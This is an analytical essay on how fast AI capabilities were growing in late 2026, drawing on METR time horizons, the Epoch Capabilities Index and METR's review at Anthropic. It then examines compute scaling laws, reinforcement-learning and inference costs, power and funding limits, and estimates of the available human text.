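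The step from inputs to capability is the weaker part of any causal model of AI. In the example, forecasters could know when reinforcement learning has to slow without knowing how much capability growth would slow with it, since better methods could make up the difference. Alexander notes that forecasters know a good deal about the construction and cost of data centres. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why scaling laws hold at all.

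Even access to a developer's internal evidence may not be enough to forecast when growth will slow. METR's staff reviewed such evidence at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae, they saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But they said they were not confident in this conclusion, and that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

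## How fast capabilities were growing in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and on 20 November it updated its time-horizon chart for public models. OpenAI published figures on its own research work the same month. All three sources suggest continued growth in AI capabilities, but their estimates of its speed differ, mainly because they cover different models and kinds of work.

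### METR's longer tasks

METR had called measurements above 16 hours on its old tasks unreliable, and the November update adds longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR found some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article puts the doubling time on the original chart at four months, which is roughly right for models released since 2023 but too short for the full series.

METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly reached about 40 hours. That is an 11-fold rise in 13 months, or roughly one doubling every 3.7 months. Starting instead from Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, the doubling time is roughly 4.0 months.

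But both results combine measurements from two task suites. If the November change lengthened GPT-6 Astra's horizon by 55%, as much as the January change lengthened GPT-5's, the doubling times become 4.5 and 6.3 months. The horizon is still growing exponentially or close to it, but we can't tell from this comparison whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. Measuring old and new models on the same tasks would settle this, but it isn't always possible. In January METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer public and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

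Human times are also harder to establish for longer tasks, because METR has to estimate the time for any task that no tester completed. ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis nine days after the update and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially once benchmarks included longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included a diagnostics appendix and a section of robustness checks in the update.

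The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America's summary of the article.

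Growth is hard to measure with a test on which models score zero, just as it is with one on which they score near 100%. If a test is far too hard for a model, its next two successors may also score close to zero, even if each is clearly better than the last. METR's staff will need graded scores, or easier versions of the task, to find out whether models' judgement is improving slowly or not at all.

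### The Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it depends less than METR's chart on any one set of tasks. The table below shows Epoch AI's published scores for four leading models. The last column gives the average yearly gain since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
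| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

These four models suggest a gradual acceleration, but Epoch AI found a break in the trend when it used more models. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Eight more months of results hardly changed the rate, so the ECI shows neither a slowdown nor a further speed-up in public models up to that point.

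Linear growth on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 14 or 15 points a year, about every four months. These are close to METR's doubling times for the full series and for recent models, respectively. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the models on METR's chart.

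### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A company's public models can lag behind its unreleased ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, the material Anthropic provided included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, figures for the training compute used in each area, benchmark results, forecasts for future models and interviews with staff.

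METR plotted the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI against time, which gave an estimated 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three new internal models, whose training finished between July and October. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae gives the range as 1.3 to 3.

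The public ECI rose much less steeply. If the top public score had also risen 1.9 times as fast from October 2025, it would have reached about 177 by September 2026, ten points above GPT-6 Astra. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic's best models were still unreleased and Naam attributes much of the company's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can double its pace without the whole industry doing so. METR itself warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

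METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and calls that share very uncertain. If it means 80% of the extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 gained, and Anthropic would otherwise be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, on METR's analysis, can't explain why it lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

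Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff using the strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, if half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half to waiting for training runs, the project still takes 54% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8 times.

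Others doubt that AI assistance is the main cause of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding makes the 80% figure less certain, but it doesn't directly contradict METR, since spending also pays for staff and experiments.

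popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers may be scaling up new training methods from very small beginnings, which would make the acceleration temporary. popst points out that the ECI sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before coding models, in popst's estimation, gave researchers any real help. That timing doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which concerns a later speed-up, when much better coding models were available. It does show that the pace can nearly double for other reasons.

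Readers can't use METR's evidence to judge between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

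The reason for secrecy is sensible, but the secrecy leaves the central claim unverified. METR's independence gives the claim some weight. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Scripps News also reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

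The redactions matter even more for forecasts because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's tentative conclusion that no major bottleneck, including data, lay ahead. Even if METR is right, its conclusion covers only one company for one year, and a data shortage could still raise the cost of progress without preventing it.

METR's estimate also bears on Anthropic's commitment to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR reviewed that part of the risk report separately on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

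### Success on companies' own research

METR's horizons come from self-contained tasks that a program can usually score. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the work their own researchers give to AI agents. From these rates, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

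Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 4 hours is only 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. (A comparison using the same models might show a larger gap, since OpenAI's October agents probably ran on newer ones.)

Differences in how long people take could account for much of the rest. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that such people can take 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own staff. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. So an agent with a 4-hour horizon on METR's tasks can have a 16-minute horizon in a company's daily work. Naam is right that nobody should read the longer figure as a description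 of ordinary research.

His claim that real-world horizons are also growing far more slowly matters more for the shape of growth. It is based only on OpenAI's data, because Google published results for just one period. The next table shows horizons estimated from the success rates that OpenAI reported for two groups of tasks, treated here as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The estimates assume that the success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve, as in METR's method.

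| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as the models on METR's chart when measured at 50% success, but barely improved at 80%. Naam uses the 80% threshold, which may explain much of the difference between his conclusion and METR's. The threshold matters here because OpenAI's success curve became flatter, unlike those in METR's original study, with success on the longer tasks rising almost as much as on the shorter ones.

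The 80% estimate is also sensitive to the measured success rates, because it lies far outside the range of the two groups. If October's success rates had been 48% and 33%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 34 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.6 hours. Success rates on tasks that take a few minutes give a better estimate of the 80% horizon.

A slow rise at the 80% success rate could still be real. Some requests fail however short they are, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models would then bring only small gains at 80% until people wrote clearer requests and fixed the tools. That would limit how useful the agents are, but it wouldn't mean the models had stopped improving.

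Length is also a poor guide to which tasks agents can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

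The overall success rate therefore depends on what researchers delegate. It will understate improvement if they give agents harder work as models improve, and overstate it if they learn which requests to avoid. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. TechRadar cautions that an increase in measurable activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

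In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania brings Naam's chart into the debate over AI timelines, using it to answer a critic who had cited METR's horizons, the ECI and another benchmark as evidence of rapid exponential growth. The chart is good evidence against expecting agents to do a researcher's job as well as they do METR's tasks, but weaker evidence against rapid growth, because its result depends so much on the threshold.

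### The readings compared

| Measure | Latest value | Shape of growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra (second-hand) | Exponential, doubling roughly every four months in recent years | Changes of task suite blur the recent rate |
| METR's evaluation-design task | No useful evaluations | Unknown | A score of zero can hide improvement |
| ECI | 167 for GPT-6 Astra | About 8 points a year before April 2024, then 14–15 | The points have no natural unit |
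| Anthropic's internal index | Growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | A steeper line since then | One company, with most of the key evidence redacted |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 46% success at 2–4 hours, 35% at 4–8 hours | Rising; the estimated horizon doubles in 5 months at 50% success and 19 months at 80% | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate |
| Google's internal tasks | 80% success at about 9 minutes | Unknown | Only one period |

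## Checking whether more computing power still improves models

Measures from late 2026 show that capability was growing quickly, but not how much of the growth came from using more computing power, or how much the next increase would improve models. If adding computing power now improves models very little, progress depends on new methods and could stop when researchers run out of them. For pre-training, forecasters can use a formula from 2022 to calculate the improvement from added computing power.

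### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They found that this formula describes the final loss well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the lowest any model can reach. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

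Researchers have to estimate the five constants from training runs, and the 2022 estimates were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
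| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Increase in parameters that halves A/N^α | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Increase in tokens that halves B/D^β | 11.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Increase in compute that halves both | 88 times | 49 times |

The last three rows follow from the exponents. Halving A/N^α means doubling N^α, which requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α), or 7.3 when α is 0.348. The corresponding factor for D is 6.7. Compute grows with N times D, so halving both terms takes 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49 times as much compute.

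The 2022 constants were wrong mainly because the fitting program averaged errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Those constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's two other methods and the refit all give about 20. The refit's standard error for β is 0.02, so halving the data term could easily take anywhere from 6.0 to 7.4 times as many tokens.

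In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan (now Anthropic's chief science officer) and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make their models 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. To test this, they used the same compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the refitted constants, Gopher's loss is 0.182 above the floor E and Chinchilla's is 0.157 above it. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

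*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its advice. Using the 2022 Chinchilla formula to predict the results of much larger runs is riskier. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a newer formula, and the two predicted these results about equally well when both were fitted to a full grid of runs. When both were fitted to only a restricted selection of the same runs, the 2022 formula's errors were six times as large as the newer one's.

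Many developers now deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,875 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training a small model this way uses more computing power than necessary to reach the same loss, but the model then needs little computing power to run.

### What steady improvement costs

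Starting from Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives the following path, on which every step halves the loss that remains above the floor.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.896 | 0.078 |
| 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.856 | 0.039 |
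| 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 7 × 10²⁸ | 1.837 | 0.020 |

Each row needs 49 times the compute of the row above. If training compute quadruples every year, a halving takes 2.8 years. If it only doubles every year, a halving takes 5.6 years. Compute has to grow exponentially to keep removing the same share of the remaining loss. Even then, the absolute improvement shrinks, from 0.078 in the first step to 0.020 in the third. More compute can't make up for a lack of text either, since an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.89.

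The law already showed these diminishing returns in 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so they aren't a sign that scaling has stopped working. A claim that scaling has stopped has to mean either that large models do worse than the law predicts or that the predicted gains are no longer useful.

The constants apply to one kind of model and one collection of text. OpenAI's losses of about 0.9 are far below the floor of 1.817 because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is easier to predict.

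### From loss to ability

A small reduction in loss can greatly improve a model's ability to complete long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. With an error rate of 4% per step, a model completes the task 1.7% of the time. Halving the error rate repeatedly, to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, raises the success rate to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. Although the error rate halves each time, the success rate is close to zero at first, then rises quickly and then more slowly.

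A model's loss can also fall without the model becoming better at mathematics, because loss is an average over all tokens and the model can lower it by getting better at spelling or at guessing common phrases. The earlier comparison of OpenAI's models showed both problems, with o1 far more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error falls as a power of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. They consider only the first claim falsifiable, because nobody who expects new abilities says exactly which ones will appear and when. That is a fair criticism of predictions about abilities in general, but a forecast of a specific benchmark score or time horizon can be proved wrong.

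### Did scaling stop in 2024?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved much less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him but calls it premature to declare model scaling dead.

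OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost $75 per million input tokens when GPT-4o cost $5, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded that as a disaster.

GPT-4.5 was probably about as good as its compute implied, and poor value because developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the scaling trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods can't have changed much in that time, so the differences between the models come mostly from compute. Extended to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, the trend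 predicted benchmark scores about the same as its actual ones or slightly lower. Applying Meta's results to another company's model is a rough method, but it doesn't support the idea that returns had collapsed.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was very likely the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve the same performance as $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was short of time and behind rivals in coding, so it applied the new techniques to a smaller model.

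That finding concerns only the final training run, so it doesn't prove that scaling ended, though it is often read that way. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. For much of that period, then, the best models provided no test of what a much larger run could do.

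### Larger pre-training runs in 2026

Developers ran such tests in 2026 but published few details. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell sharply that year, which the company credits partly to investment in computing. This fall is the clearest sign that investing in pre-training still improves models.

OpenAI's losses also show that estimating the floor from a scaling law can be badly misleading. On the refitted exponents, ten times as much compute removes 34% of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute and lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.876. If that drop of 0.034 was 34% of GPT-4's loss above the floor, the floor was near 0.81. By November 2026, OpenAI had models below 0.8. Either better methods and data had changed the curve, or the exponents for code differ from those for ordinary text. A forecaster couldn't have known which in early 2025, and would have been wrong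 to announce that pre-training was nearly finished.

The evidence for Anthropic's models is less direct. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos's jump in capability, considers larger training compute a likely cause. It quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, that training the model took around 10²⁷ operations. That would be at least ten times as many as most of the company's 2026 models used. Anthropic pointed to research advances its staff had made without much help from AI, but kept the details secret.

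In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that if an unusually large increase in compute produced the jump, Anthropic can't keep repeating it. METR, which saw internal records, was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. More compute could still explain the jump if Anthropic concentrated its supply in one large run, but Todd's pessimistic conclusion would still hold, because no company can put more than all of its training compute into a single model.

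### Reinforcement learning with a ceiling

Pre-training loss follows a power law, which keeps falling towards a floor. For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found an S-curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to compare training recipes, and measured each model's success rate R on problems kept out of training. The results fit

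R(C) = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate before it, M is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b is the steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a logistic curve.

With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for M, 10,000 chip-hours for C_mid and 1 for b, the success rate is 24% after 1,000 chip-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours adds 16 percentage points, and the next tenfold increase adds about 3.

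The researchers used the early part of a run to predict the rest, and the predictions were accurate for runs of up to 100,000 chip-hours. Some choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached its performance ceiling. Other choices changed the ceiling itself, which was higher for a larger base model. So a developer whose reinforcement learning has stopped producing gains may be able to get more with a better training recipe or more pre-training.

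The fitted ceilings were well below 100%, so test saturation doesn't fully explain them. They are good evidence that one recipe, applied to one model and one set of problems, eventually stops producing gains, but they aren't evidence of a ceiling on reinforcement learning in general, because a developer can also add harder problems.

### Longer thinking and Ord's cost argument

Reasoning models can also use more compute per answer by writing out more intermediate steps, which researchers call inference scaling. A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra steps with every request.

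The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the gains from reasoning models came from longer thinking, which reinforcement learning had taught them to use productively. In the charts he used, which OpenAI published with o1, raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much thinking. Scores rose about half as steeply with more reinforcement learning on a logarithmic axis, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much training.

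Ord estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation, which had taken 100 times more pre-training compute, would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford the first such increase because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning starts at a millionth of the pre-training budget, a millionfold increase only doubles the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply that total by about 500,000, which developers could not afford.

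Epoch AI's estimates are more favourable to reinforcement learning. It found that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at about a hundredth of the cost. But it agrees with Ord that this advantage can't last. It cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget would match it after eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth could last little more than a year and that developers would then return to larger total training runs, whereas Ord expected compute to contribute less to progress.

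The cost of long thinking is a weaker objection than it looks, because prices are falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026) measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in 1.8 years. Falling prices don't by themselves maintain the growth rate at the frontier, though. If each new level of ability takes ten times as much thinking as the one before, and costs fall 13-fold a year, a developer gains only about one level a year unless it spends more on each request.

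Ord's numbers come from charts that don't label compute values and cover only one early model and one contest, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The argument about the starting point doesn't depend on those ratios.

### Hooker and the AI100 panel

Sara Hooker, a former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes the broadest case against relying on compute. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her examples, which Dubach (2026) repeats in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, are that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and that Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many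 parameters. Hooker also found this pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

The Llama comparison is impressive even allowing for the small model's long training. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about five times as much compute as training Llama 3 8B. The scaling law predicts a lower loss for Falcon, 1.93 against 2.02. Llama 3 8B must have outperformed it because Meta had better data and methods, as Hooker claims.

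But Llama 3 8B is also the newer model. Comparing models from different years shows that methods improved, but it doesn't show what extra compute would have achieved with the same methods. The Llama 3 family offers more direct evidence, since its benchmark scores rose with compute from the smallest model to the largest. Better methods can even make a large training run more attractive, because the developer gets more from every operation.

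Hooker's claim that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss is better supported. An investor who pays for a run 49 times as large can roughly predict the loss it will reach, but not which tasks the model will do or what customers will pay for them. Drawing on experience of training models, Beren (2026) adds in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that practitioners often know what works without having a good theoretical explanation. A large model may therefore disappoint because of mistakes in the run, so one failure is weak evidence about the limits of scale.

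Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the November 2026 report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, so the panel's view isn't independent of hers. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

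The panel is right that the frontier has moved towards reasoning. That changes where developers use compute but doesn't necessarily reduce how much they need, since long reasoning uses a lot of it. OpenAI's 2026 losses are also hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training no longer matters much. The panel doesn't forecast a plateau, either. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a list of takeaways in which the panel says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five.

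### Chips, power and money

Even if more compute still improves models, developers may be unable to keep increasing it. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow by the end of the decade. Electric power set the lowest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and chip production set the next lowest, at about 9 × 10²⁹. The lower figure is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Under the refitted scaling law, that increase would remove about 80% of the loss above the floor.

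Power is also the bottleneck that depends most on local consent. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can train a model across several sites instead of one enormous one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but this makes training harder to manage. Chip factories take years to build but face fewer local vetoes.

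Developers may run out of money first. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost around $500 million. At constant prices, a run with 49 times the compute would cost about $25 billion, and another 49-fold increase would bring the cost to $1.2 trillion. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Morgan Stanley projected $2.9 trillion for all data-centre construction to 2028. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of training, but a developer could hardly pay for the second increase within a few years.

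Investors will keep paying only if they expect a return. The AI100 panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) is more optimistic, partly because Anthropic made an operating profit in the first two quarters of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, told The Guardian that stalled progress was unlikely but a clear possibility, and that it could cause a financial crash. A crash would make the technical problem worse, since developers would lose funding for compute just when they needed to search for new methods.

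### Slower compute growth and time horizons

How much a compute slowdown would delay longer time horizons depends on what else drives progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the research behind better algorithms also needs compute. Since horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

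The delay is much shorter if algorithms can improve without more compute. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic improvements account for 60–80% of progress, and compute and data for the rest. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes a less specific slowdown, in which the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and the doubling time returns to seven months by 2027.

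The table turns these views into dates. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon at 50% success in September 2026 and a doubling time of four months. In the middle two rows, the growth rate of compute halves immediately.

| Assumption | Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Compute supplies 20–40% of progress, and algorithms improve as before | 4.4–5 months | June–July 2027 | October 2028 – January 2029 |
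| Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth | 8 months | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Return to the seven-month trend | 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Assuming that growth in horizons is strictly proportional to growth in compute probably overstates the effect of scarcer compute. Both could grow steadily without one depending on the other, and when horizons later grew faster, METR saw no faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. But assuming that algorithms would improve as before probably understates the effect, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and their experiments would compete with training runs for it.

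## Estimating how much human text exists and when it runs out

The largest training run that electric power would allow in 2030, about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would need roughly 820 trillion tokens of text at 20 tokens per parameter, more than 50 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how much text is available in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they rewrote in 2024 as a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the new version, they estimate the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expect the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

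### Counting the web

Google's index is a reasonable stand-in for the part of the web that a crawler can reach. To estimate its size, Villalobos and colleagues used a large sample of web pages to find how often each of 100 words appears, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

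The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive behind most public training sets, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the calculation is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is a little higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because it comes from simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the number of pages is uncertain. Common Crawl has 75 billion different pages and about 130 trillion tokens.

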